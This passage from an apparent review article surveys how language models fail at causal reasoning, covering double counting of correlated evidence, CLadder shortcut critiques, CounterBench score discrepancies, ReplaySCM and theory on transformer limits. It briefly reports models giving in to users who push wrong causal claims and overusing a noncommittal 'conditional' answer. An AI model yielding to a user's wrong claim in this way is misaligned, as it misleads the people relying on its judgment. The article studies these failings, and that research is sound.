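Collider questions test whether a model invents a link between unrelated causes. The factory text poses the opposite problem. The storm causes both the power cut and the road closure, and a reasoner may overlook the link between them. The closest test of whether models overlook such links is *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), which looked for correlation neglect. A source that issues several reports is a common cause of them, like the storm, so if the source is mistaken, its reports tend to be wrong together.

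In each of the 2,976 cases, a model had to estimate the probability of an unknown yes-or-no fact from two sources with three reports each. Each report had a 65% chance of being correct. The researchers varied the correlation between reports from the same source. At 0 the three reports err independently, and at 1 they are effectively copies. The prompt stated all of this, so every case had an exact answer.

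That answer is naturally expressed as the number of independent reports that three agreeing reports from one source are worth. The table compares the exact value with the weight that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, gave them in late October 2026.

| Dependence between a source's reports | Exact value | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
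| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

The larger Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 of the 2,976 cases, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 2,975.

If a fact has even odds and two sources each give three copies of a report that says yes, there are only two pieces of evidence, and the probability is 0.78. Haiku counts each source's three copies as 2.91 reports, which gives 0.97, close to the 0.98 from counting all six reports as independent. Two older open models did worse. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B counted three copies as 3.4 reports, and Google's Gemma 3 27B counted them as 5.5.

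Haiku also overweighted reports that were independent, so dependence between reports does not fully explain its error. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, instead underweighted the reports. In more than half of its answers, it repeated the starting probability.

Many participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiments made mistakes because they did not notice that the messages overlapped. That explanation fits Haiku less well, since the prompt stated both the overlap and its strength.

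Shao and colleagues found that telling a model to count each source only once, a common precaution, can increase its error. Opus and Sol followed the instruction literally and discarded good evidence whenever the reports were not copies. When the reports were fully independent, their average squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044. For Haiku, the instruction cut the error by 0.030 when the reports were copies and raised it by about as much when they were independent. The instruction therefore helps a model that double counts when its sources repeat each other, but it makes an already accurate model worse.

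The near-perfect scores depend on a very explicit prompt. In a follow-up on 998 of the cases, the researchers left out the exact figures and described the dependence in words, as one of four levels. Both models had previously matched the exact answer in all 998 cases, but now Opus matched it in 319 and Sol in 435. These counts are not quite a fair measure of error, because the models no longer had the numbers used to calculate the exact answer. Both still adjusted for the level of dependence. The follow-up is closer to everyday use, since ordinary reports and news articles seldom state a correlation to four decimal places.

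*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models tested are at least somewhat sensitive to shared sources, but that the effect of a repeated message depends on what the model already favours. Models adopt a wrong answer from outside more often when they already found it plausible. Three AI agents that share a model family or a set of documents can therefore supply much less evidence than three independent agents would, and the mistakes they share are the ones a similar model is most likely to accept.

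These experiments test what can be inferred from the reports about their common cause. The factory problem instead requires the probability that two effects occur together, though both calculations have to account for the common cause.

### Opposing effects

Netting is the hardest of the three errors to find in published tests. Two sets of experiments come close to testing it, but each leaves out an essential part.

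One test uses neuron diagrams, which the philosopher David Lewis popularized for arguing about causation. Each circle in a diagram represents an event that either happens or doesn't. An arrow from one circle to another means the first event triggers the second, and a line ending in a dot means the first blocks the second. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, rewrote 25 diagrams as plain text. For each diagram, they asked models whether the last event happens and what caused it to happen or not.

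One of the diagrams contains two opposing paths from the same event. Event A starts a chain that leads to E unless F happens and blocks it. Event C starts two processes at once, one that would trigger F and one that prevents it. The rules make these two effects cancel exactly, so E happens because of A, and C makes no difference.

GPT-4 followed every path correctly and worked out that F does not happen. It then reversed the last step, concluding that E does not happen because F does not.

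GPT-3.5 named the right causes for only 1 of the 25 diagrams in July 2023. Later models did better, though not steadily.

| Model | Tested | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023–24 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| o3-mini | Feb 2025 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Feb 2025 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Feb 2025 | 14 | 9 | 2 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. In 2025 Vervoort and Nikolaev asked for short answers and only for the earliest causes, which they suggest may explain why o3-mini did worse than the older GPT-4. Philosophers also dispute what counts as a cause in these diagrams, and the answer key follows specialists' intuitions. There is no dispute about whether the last event happens, and GPT-4 got that right for 23 of the 25 diagrams. Its two failures were the diagram above and a longer one in which one event blocks a second that would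 have blocked a third. On the four most tangled diagrams, with crossing or interrupted paths, its account of the causes failed.

In a neuron diagram, a block always overrides the other effects, so the outcome never depends on how large they are. The test is therefore a good way to check whether a model can follow several paths at once, but not whether it would subtract 11 from 12 in the overtime problem.

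A netting question also requires the reasoner to change one cause and leave the rest alone. González and Nori (2024) tested this in *Does Reasoning Emerge?* by asking models whether a number is divisible by 6, which is true if it is divisible by both 2 and 3. They then asked the same question on the supposition that the number were divisible by 3, so that the answer depended on whether it was even. GPT-3.5 made almost no mistakes on the direct questions but got more than 25% of the hypothetical ones wrong. GPT-4's error rate stayed low. Among numbers not divisible by 3, the supposition should change the answer for half, and the share calculated from GPT-4's answers was 50.5%.

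WhatIfBench, introduced in *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), tests the same ability with far more open-ended questions. Its 220 questions come from sources such as the *xkcd What If* site and forums on alternate history, and include what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The model writes a free-form answer that has to trace the effects of the change through technology, nature or society. Another model, GPT-5.4, then turns the answer into a causal graph and gives two grades, one for the share of the graph's causal links that the answer's text supports, and one for how well the answer covers the mechanisms and constraints listed for that question in the benchmark. The final score is the average of the two, out of 100.

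The test covered six models, Qwen3-Max from 2025 and five from early 2026. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1 scored between 52 and 55.1. All six supported their causal links better on scientific and technical questions than on historical and social ones, where institutions and people react to the change and to one another.

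Among weak answers, those scoring below 60, the most common fault in every model was a causal gap, meaning an unsupported link or a missing step between a cause and its supposed consequence. It appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Some weak answers also drifted from the premise, for instance by going back to describing the world as it actually is. This happened in 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and between 30% and 39% of the other models'.

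These scores have three limitations. The grader comes from the same company as the top-scoring model. Its final scores correlated with human judgements at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between one person's judgements and another's. The first grade only checks whether an answer supports its own links, so a false answer can score well if it is well argued.

WhatIfBench measures whether a model can trace a change through several mechanisms, which it must do before it can weigh opposing effects against each other. The questions have no single correct outcome, so there is no true net effect to check an answer against, and none of the five types of failure the researchers counted is stating a net effect without support. An answer that mentioned a gain and a loss and declared them equal might or might not lose points for a causal gap. Neither WhatIfBench nor the neuron diagrams contain a case like the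 factory's overtime shift, where the direction of the result depends on the sizes of two opposing effects, so they give no estimate of how often models cancel such effects without grounds.

### What 2026 models still get wrong

The clearest errors in models from the second half of 2026 are double counting by Claude Haiku 5.5 and inconsistent probabilities for exclusive outcomes from Qwen3.8-27B. Both models ran with reasoning off, as did GPT-6 Luna, which underused the evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got almost everything right, but they ran with reasoning on at a low setting. They are also more expensive models. The full set of 14,400 questions cost $80.06 with Opus and $1.26 with Haiku. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much of the difference came from the reasoning and how much from the stronger models.

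Unsupported causal steps also persisted in the best models of early 2026, at least in long free-form answers. Several of those models now have newer versions, which WhatIfBench's published scores do not cover.

The worst mistakes about independent causes come from older systems. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro were the models found to explain away in the wrong direction. The 2026 collider study found that newer and larger models were generally steadier, and that irrelevant text threw off smaller and older ones more easily. It included some 2025 models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not the late-2026 models that Shao and colleagues tested. The evidence on following opposing paths is the oldest, since Vervoort and Nikolaev last tested models on their diagrams in February 2025.

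## Do high benchmark scores show causal reasoning?

Tests of single errors can catch a model double counting or explaining away too weakly, but the usual evidence that language models reason causally is a high score on a broader benchmark. The best known is CLadder, released by Zhijing Jin and colleagues in 2023. Current reasoning models answer more than 90% of its questions correctly. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores most likely come from superficial patterns in the questions. They make a strong case that such patterns exist, but a weaker one that the best models rely on them.

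### How CLadder makes its questions

CLadder is a program that writes questions. It picks a question type, a causal graph, some probabilities and a story that gives the variables names, and then turns all this into English with sentence templates. Because the program knows the graph and the probabilities, it can also calculate the correct answer, which is always yes or no. The ten question types cover observations, interventions and counterfactuals. Here is an item in CLadder's style, made from the factory's figures:

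> Assume a world in which the only causal link is a direct effect of overtime on breakdowns. The probability of a breakdown is 5% on days without overtime and 16% on days with overtime. Will running overtime increase the chance of a breakdown?

In this world, nothing causes both overtime and breakdowns, so the answer is yes. If busy weeks caused both, a solver would have to compare overtime days with other days within busy weeks and within quiet weeks, then average the two differences, weighted by how common each kind of week is.

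Jin and colleagues also wrote CausalCoT, a prompt for such questions that has the model work through Jin's six steps in order, from extracting the causal graph to doing the arithmetic. It seems to help only modestly outside CLadder. When Wang and colleagues, who built WhatIfBench, tried it with GPT-5.5 in 2026, the model's score on their open-ended questions rose by 2.6 points out of 100.

To measure progress on CLadder, Clarke and colleagues reran the program that generates its questions and produced 9,866 new ones. Guessing would score about 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 71.0%. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 81.4% with reasoning off and 94.7% with reasoning on.

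### The case against the scores

You can answer the overtime question without reading the first sentence. The second number is bigger than the first and the question contains the word "increase", so the answer is yes. In general, this shortcut should often fail. Cheryl's migraines, for instance, are far more common on days when she eats a banana, though bananas don't cause them. But Clarke and colleagues found that in CLadder's questions about the average effect of an intervention, comparing the first two probabilities separates the yes answers from the no answers almost perfectly, even though some of these questions contain seven.

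The collider questions are even more predictable. Each gives a correlation between two causes of a shared effect and asks whether one cause affects the other. Regardless of the correlation, the program's answer is no, or yes if the question is whether one cause does *not* affect the other.

To find out how well such patterns alone predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were surface features of the question, such as its length, the first, second and last probabilities, which of these was larger, and whether words like "increase" or "not" appeared. It had no access to the causal graph. On questions left out of its training, it scored 86.8%, higher than GPT-5.5 with reasoning off. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues had earlier ranked CLadder among the benchmarks least open to this kind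 of shortcut.

Language models can learn the patterns too. Four open models that had probably never been trained on CLadder scored between 52.1% and 63.9% on the new questions. After training on 2,000 public CLadder questions, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. Commercial models may have been accidentally trained on CLadder questions, since more than 20 other evaluations have used its data and many public repositories contain copies. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text unprompted. Testing on new questions doesn't solve this problem, because a model can learn which answers the program's questions tend to have without memorizing any particular question.

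Their remaining evidence comes from deleting parts of the questions. When they removed the background conditions, the causal graph, or both, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Even when they removed the first probability, the second, or all of them, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

Small deletions could also sharply reduce accuracy. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but got it wrong almost every time after "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variable names, its accuracy was 8%.

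### Do the models actually use the shortcuts?

The random forest learned from thousands of CLadder questions with their answers. Its score proves that shortcuts exist, but a model that has never seen CLadder would have no way of knowing them. The claim about frontier models therefore depends on whether they have seen CLadder, which is plausible but hard to check, and on whether they behave as though they had learned the shortcuts. Clarke and colleagues' results for each question type allow a rough check of that behaviour.

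| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, reasoning off | GPT-5.5, reasoning on | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect on those who received the treatment | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Collider | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Counterfactual with fixed rules | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

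GPT-5.6 Sol got 30% of the collider questions wrong, although they have the easiest shortcut in the benchmark. That would be odd for a model that had learned the program's patterns. In counterfactual questions with fixed rules, causes always produce their effects and the solver has to follow the logic. On these questions, the random forest did no better than chance, while both reasoning models scored above 93%.

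This isn't conclusive, since a language model might find patterns that the chosen features miss. The small models trained on 16,000 questions scored above 94% overall, so they almost certainly got most of the fixed-rule questions right, but we don't know whether they learned the logic or another shortcut. Still, the two reasoning models did very well on questions where the known shortcuts fail.

Turning reasoning on also raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 points. The gain probably comes from working the problem out, because the model could draw on the same training in both modes and comparing two numbers doesn't take long deliberation. The model wasn't relying on prior knowledge either, since it scored 95.2% on the version of CLadder whose stories contradict common sense and 94.2% on the easy version.

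The overtime question still has an obvious answer when its first sentence, which states the graph, is deleted, because most readers would assume there is no hidden common cause. In harder questions, the remaining text often reveals the structure. For example, a list of breakdown rates for busy and quiet weeks, with and without overtime, shows which variables the questioner thinks matter. Strictly speaking, the answer is no longer determined, but a competent reader would usually guess it. We would therefore expect a small drop in accuracy from a good reasoner as well as from a model using shortcuts.

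The scores without the probabilities are also less damning than they look. Sensible guessing can be right more than half the time, although Clarke and colleagues expected accuracy to fall to 50%. Suppose a question gives two probabilities, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and one is deleted. If the remaining one is 0.8, the missing one is smaller 80% of the time. Always guessing the more likely comparison is right 75% of the time on average. The exact figure for CLadder depends on how the program draws its numbers, but a model could score 61% to 71% just by making good use of the remaining information.

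Even with every number deleted, a model can often answer questions in the easy version of CLadder correctly from the subject of the story, because the causal effects run in consistent directions across all 37 stories with real-world variables. The model could have learned those directions from CLadder itself, or it could know from ordinary reading which way such effects usually go. The deletion test can't distinguish between these explanations. It would be more informative if models could answer "not enough information", because choosing yes or no would then be a mistake.

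The "hard-working" result is the most difficult to excuse, because no correct calculation depends on that word. But it appears to come from GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. The question asked about the overall probability of an event, like the factory's 18% of late parts. On questions of this type, GPT-5.2 scored 74.9% with reasoning off and 99.1% with it on. When a model has to estimate a weighted average in one step, trivial changes in wording may well move its estimate above or below the cutoff.

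CLadder's overall score is weak evidence of causal reasoning, since a classifier that never looks at the graph gets 87%. Scores on particular question types are more informative, especially where the classifier fails. Clarke and colleagues recommend either always reporting a simple baseline like this next to a model's score or keeping the question generator private.

### A puzzle in CounterBench

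Models that can reason about causes in general should also do well on a similar benchmark built by other researchers. *CounterBench*, first released in 2025 by Chen, Singh and colleagues, contains about 1,200 counterfactual questions with invented variable names, so prior knowledge doesn't help. The answers follow from formal rules applied to a stated set of causal relations. Clarke and colleagues gave these questions to models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and every model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. They conclude that high performance on CLadder does not generalize.

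Models three years apart in ability all score 50% on CounterBench, which is suspicious. One possible reason is a faulty answer key, but the answers can't be random, because the random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench after training only on CLadder. The four open models trained on CLadder also beat chance there, scoring 59.2% to 71.5%.

These results fit poorly with the main argument. The patterns learned from CLadder evidently carry over to CounterBench, so if the frontier models had relied on the same patterns, they should have beaten chance too. Clarke and colleagues accept that the frontier models do not seem to use the features that helped the random forest. If so, the CounterBench results count against the simplest version of the shortcut explanation.

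The chance-level scores that Clarke and colleagues found may be wrong. Two months earlier, Wang and colleagues tested six frontier models on CounterBench and found scores from 76.7% to 85.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6% in that study, but in Clarke and colleagues' study it scored 51.9% with reasoning off and 50.3% with it on.

A gap of more than 30 points must come from the way the researchers ran the test. Clarke and colleagues used what they call a one-word prompt, presumably one that asks for a bare yes or no. With reasoning off, a model given this prompt can't write out any calculation before it answers. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) notes that models did little better than chance in the original 2025 study too. But a prompting method called CoIn, which has the model evaluate each inference step and go back when one looks unpromising, reached 93% in that study, so a language model can answer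 these questions.

A short prompt doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also failed with reasoning on, which let them work privately before answering. A fault in how the researchers collected the answers would explain it. If yes and no are about equally common in the answer key, recording the same word for nearly every question would give every model a score of about 50%. Accuracy figures alone can't confirm this. Until someone reconciles the two studies, the 50% scores are poor evidence of what the models can do.

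The higher scores don't prove causal reasoning either, because the random forest scored 79.1%, within the range of the six frontier models. CounterBench is better than CLadder at excluding prior knowledge, but it seems just as solvable from surface patterns.

### Other ways to test

Both benchmarks require a yes or no answer, even though the evidence sometimes doesn't settle the question. CausalT5K, a 2026 benchmark by Longling Geng and colleagues, tests whether a model refuses to endorse a causal claim when it should, whether it gives in to a user who pushes a wrong one, and whether it mistakes an observed association for the effect of an intervention. According to Clarke and colleagues, Geng's team objects that CLadder's repetitive templates miss mistakes that appear in more natural language. CLadder is the better test of whether a model can calculate an answer to a fully specified problem,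 but CausalT5K better tests whether it can judge when to commit to an answer.

Adding a third option creates another problem, because a model can overuse it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a similarly named test, CausalT3, in which a counterfactual claim can be valid, invalid or conditional on facts not given. On invalid claims, GPT-5.2 scored 20%, against 75% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time, a habit that a yes/no benchmark could not have revealed. The test had only 100 counterfactual items, but the difference between the models is far too large to be chance.

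*RE-IMAGINE* (2025) deals with memorization by altering problems that models may already know. It starts from GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level arithmetic word problems, and represents each one as a graph of calculation steps. In one version, the researchers add a yes-or-no condition and a yes-or-no outcome to the graph, then ask what the outcome would have been if the condition had been different. This is close to González and Nori's test with numbers divisible by 6, and it uses the same two quantities:

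- The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would have failed without the condition, in cases where both occurred.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the condition would have brought about the outcome, in cases where neither occurred.

The researchers measured how inconsistent each model's answers were with the true values. OpenAI's o1 did best, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama models did worst. The comparison used only 50 problems, and the models are now old. The method separates recall from calculation better than CLadder does, because remembering the answer to the original problem does not help once the condition changes. However, the causal structure is just arithmetic, with no uncertainty and no common causes to adjust for. As with any generator, a model could also learn the patterns in the problems it produces.

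The most demanding of these tests, *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026), requires the language model to write a working causal model. Its 1,300 problems are built from small systems of on/off variables. Each problem shows tables of what happened in several situations, including interventions that forced some variables on or off. The language model has to write a rule for every variable that has causes, using only "not", "and", "or" and two similar operators. A program runs the rules on the situations in the prompt and on new interventions, and compares the results with those of the true system. In the simplest case, Y is on when R is off, and forcing R on turns Y off, so the rule "Y = not R" reproduces both observations but "Y = R" fails.

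Any set of rules that behaves correctly gets full credit, however the model writes it. A guess is very unlikely to succeed, because one wrong rule usually causes an error in at least one of the new situations. The table gives the share of problems in which a system's rules reproduced every situation, old and new. In the easiest setting, the prompt gives the order in which variables can affect one another. The hardest setting hides both this order and which variables have no causes (the "roots").

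| System | Order given | Order hidden | Order and roots hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.4% | 29.2% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.2% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 12.0% | 3% |
| Symbolic search program | 59.6% | 53.6% | 56% |

The first two settings have 250 problems each and the last has 100. The language models had one attempt and no tools. The test dates from the first half of 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The search program, which looks directly for rules that fit the tables, also failed on many problems, because several systems can fit the same limited set of observations. Batzoglou therefore made a stricter version, adding situations until no search found another set of rules that fit. In this version, whenever a language model's rules matched all the situations in the prompt, they also matched all the new ones. The models still did worse when the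 order was hidden, so ambiguous evidence doesn't explain the difference.

When the order was hidden, GPT-5.4 found most of the arrows in the causal graph, scoring 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missing and invented arrows. But it got the whole graph right in only 28% of problems. A benchmark that gave credit for each arrow would have made it look close to mastering the task. GPT-5.4 did far better when it started from a working set of rules and had to find a different set that fitted the same tables, along with an intervention that would distinguish the two. It succeeded at this in 84% of hidden-order problems.

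Of these tests, ReplaySCM best shows whether a model can build a causal account that holds up under new interventions. But it tests a narrower ability than the factory problem requires. Its systems are small and deterministic, every variable is visible, and the evidence comes in tables, so a model could do well on it and still misread a paragraph about two suppliers.

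## Why do language models make these errors?

A model can misread a paragraph about two suppliers, or read it correctly and then miscalculate, and these errors may have different causes. Some researchers blame shortcuts, such as assuming that whatever a story mentions first is the cause. Others blame limits on what the network can compute, or the way companies train it. More than one of these explanations can be true, and what explains the errors of a small 2023 model may not apply to a large one from late 2026.

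### Shortcuts in reading a story

The most detailed evidence for shortcuts comes from *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had models write roughly 2,500 short stories, each following a chain of causes fixed in advance. They then showed a model the story without the chain and asked, for ten groups of events, whether one event caused another. To check the stories, some of the researchers tried to rebuild the chains from a sample of 100 without seeing the answers, and got 98 right. The team tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024. The results below are for GPT-4o.

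Some stories told the events in causal order and others in reverse. One reversed story starts with a charity fundraiser, moves back to the wine tasting that made it possible, and ends with the art exhibition that led to the tasting. The story states every causal link. GPT-4o did very well on the stories in causal order and much worse on the reversed ones, where it often took the event mentioned first for the cause. Its performance on the reversed stories fell as they got longer.

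Prior knowledge was another shortcut. In one story, a stressful job causes lack of sleep, which makes the character happier, which improves her thinking. According to the story, then, the stressful job led to more happiness. GPT-4o tended to answer questions about such links from common sense instead, even though the story presented the events in causal order.

Neither asking for a chain of thought nor adding worked examples to the prompt helped much with either problem. The researchers got much better results by having GPT-4o write out the causal graph for the whole story and then reading the answers off the graph without consulting the model again. This raised accuracy on reversed stories to the level of the other stories. GPT-4o's direct answers about a reversed story often contradicted its own graph of the same story.

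When the researchers gave GPT-4o both its graph and the reversed story, the whole gain disappeared. They conjecture that building a complete graph forces the model to work through the text, and that the model returns to the shortcut when given the text again.

They then repeated the test with real causal claims from CauseNet, a large collection extracted from Wikipedia and other web pages. One version of the stories used sentences a model wrote for the claims, and the other used sentences from the web. About 5% of the claims conflicted with the model's judgments of what is typical. For example, one chain led from streambank erosion to higher prices. The researchers collected 100 stories with such conflicts and 100 without, all told in causal order.

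| Stories | Direct question | Chain of thought | Read off the model's graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Model-written, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Real sentences, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Real sentences, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

Some of the errors in the conflict rows may come from a misunderstanding. Someone who answers that erosion doesn't raise prices may be describing the real world rather than the story, just as a reader of the factory text might add an arrow from the power cut to output. This explanation doesn't apply to the reversed stories, because nothing in them contradicts common sense.

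The graph method also had an advantage in these stories because they were chains, in which every event affects all the later ones. Once the model has put the events in order, every answer follows from the order. The factory graph isn't a chain. It contains a collider and a fork, in which a common cause such as the storm has two effects. Yamin and colleagues tested such structures too. In one story, heavy rain causes a power outage and flooded streets, which together cause a traffic jam. GPT-4o did somewhat worse on these stories than on chains, and extracting the graph brought little improvement.

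*CausalBN-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for building causal graphs, reports that model-made graphs often contain many more arrows than the true ones. It attributes this to similar habits, partly relying on prior knowledge and partly matching local patterns. The extra arrows could explain why some models treat independent causes as linked. But most of the evidence on stories concerns whether one event causes another, while the errors in the factory problem come from combining several causes.

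### Do newer models still fall back on prior knowledge?

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested GPT-4o and the reasoning version of GPT-5 on questions that require both a given premise and the model's own knowledge. For example, if heavy rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables, does heavy rain improve Timmy's health?

When the premise agreed with what the models already knew, they scored between 90% and 100%. When it added something new, like Timmy's vegetables, they scored between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted their knowledge, they scored at about chance level. Training GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its score on new information to about 90% but hardly helped with contradictions.

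Some of the contradictory questions are debatable, though. In one, the premise is that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the model must say whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth. To answer yes, a model must accept the premise and ignore everything else it has learned about how heavy rain affects cacti.

The same difficulty appears outside causal questions. *Exploring the question "Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning"* (CosmicAI, 2026) describes a test in which researchers swapped the meanings of familiar programming symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction, or replaced the symbols with letters from a rare script. The prompt stated the new rules. Of 11 models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro followed them consistently, and even it failed on programs with nested loops.

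Prior knowledge can also give a model an advantage that disappears when the names change. In *Vernier* (Yu, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 84.5% of a set of everyday counterfactual questions correctly, but only 50.5% after Yu replaced the key words with placeholders such as X₁. Everyday questions depend on what the words mean, so even a good reasoner would lose accuracy here. On CLadder, where the answer depends only on the numbers and the graph, accuracy fell by 8 points, and in larger samples such gaps were too small to distinguish from zero.

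Yu argues that the model still has the information it needs in the placeholder version but reads it out wrongly. To test this, Yu copied the network's internal state at the moment of answering from the named version into the placeholder version. The answers then matched those of the named version 97% of the time, compared with 68.5% when the copied state came from an unrelated question. This locates the answer inside the network, but it is weaker evidence that the placeholder version already had the information, because the copied state could have supplied it.

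### What a network can compute in one pass

Another explanation is the design of the network. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which process text in a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles every position in the text in parallel, but depends on the results of the layer before it. A model that answers immediately can therefore carry out only a fixed number of steps that depend on one another, however long the text is.

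*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved about this limit. It compares transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input length. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that writes no intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰.

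This matters for causal questions because many of them are about paths. For example, overtime can affect output only if a path of arrows leads from overtime to output. *Let Me Think!* (2025) takes the theory as evidence that a transformer of fixed depth can't directly determine whether two points in an arbitrary graph are connected. The theory doesn't prove this, because nobody has shown that path-finding lies outside TC⁰. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of the input length, but this was still unproven as of August 2026.

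A chain of thought removes the limit because the network makes another full pass after each piece of text it writes, with that text added to its input. Theorists have used this to prove that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. For each step of the machine, the transformer records the symbol written and the direction moved. To read the current cell, it adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up the symbol written then.

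With enough written steps, a transformer can solve every problem in PTIME. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for networks whose internal values have only three levels, if the network grows slightly with the length of the calculation. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that running the same layers repeatedly can replace some of the written steps.

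Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer gains little from a very short chain of thought, one whose number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Under standard assumptions, it still can't find paths in every directed graph or solve every set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C". A causal graph in which causes always produce their effects can be written as rules of this kind.

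This theory fits the finding that GPT-5.5 gained 13 points on CLadder when it could reason before answering. But it doesn't explain the errors in the factory problem. The theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, while the longest path in the factory graph has only two arrows. Calculating the chance of a late part takes two multiplications and one addition, which are well within TC⁰. The theorems prove only that suitable settings of the network exist, and training may not find them. The theory also doesn't explain why a chain of thought failed to help GPT-4o with reversed stories, since the chain should have given the model the extra steps it needed.

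### Matching patterns instead of combining steps

A model with enough computing power for a problem could still solve it in a way that doesn't generalize. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued this in *Faith and Fate*, using long multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about picking the best numbers from a list. Each task has a computation graph, in which arrows run to every intermediate result from the results it depends on. In the graph for the late-part calculation, two products lead into a sum.

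At the time, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly in 59% of cases, and ChatGPT in 55%. Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems up to a certain size. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had seen and failed on larger ones. Training it on fully worked solutions gave the same result. Continuing to train it well past the point where its accuracy levelled off, at a cost of $50,000, didn't help.

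They concluded that the models match parts of a new problem to fragments of calculations from their training and string the fragments together. The partly correct answers support this. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 347 × 268 must end in 6 because 7 × 8 = 56. Models learned such patterns and often got the first and last digits of a product right even when the answer as a whole was wrong.

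Their other explanation is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself completes 50 steps without a mistake about 60% of the time.

Each of the three typical errors uses a formula that is right for a different problem, which pattern matching would explain. Textbooks often include exercises on the chance that at least one of two independent things goes wrong. A model that matched the supplier text to such an exercise would wrongly answer 0.37. This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody has traced such an answer back to training examples.

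*Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) examines how models combine causal effects. A storm raises the chance of a power cut by 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55. If a power cut raises the chance that the food in the plant's freezer spoils by 0.6, and storms affect the food in no other way, then a storm raises the chance of spoilage by 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33.

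A test of this kind can check whether the model's figure for the whole path is correct and whether it agrees with the model's figures for the parts. A model that answered 0.5 and 0.6 for the parts and 0.3 for the whole would be wrong about the storm but consistent with itself, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

Maasch and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama, Phi and GPT families on a math word problem. Their answers ranged from wrong and inconsistent to correct and consistent. Errors increased with the complexity of the causal paths for every model except o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Either accumulating errors or a limit on how much a model can do in one pass could explain this increase. o1's result suggests that longer reasoning can overcome either one, but the evidence comes from a single simple problem.

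### Is the architecture to blame?

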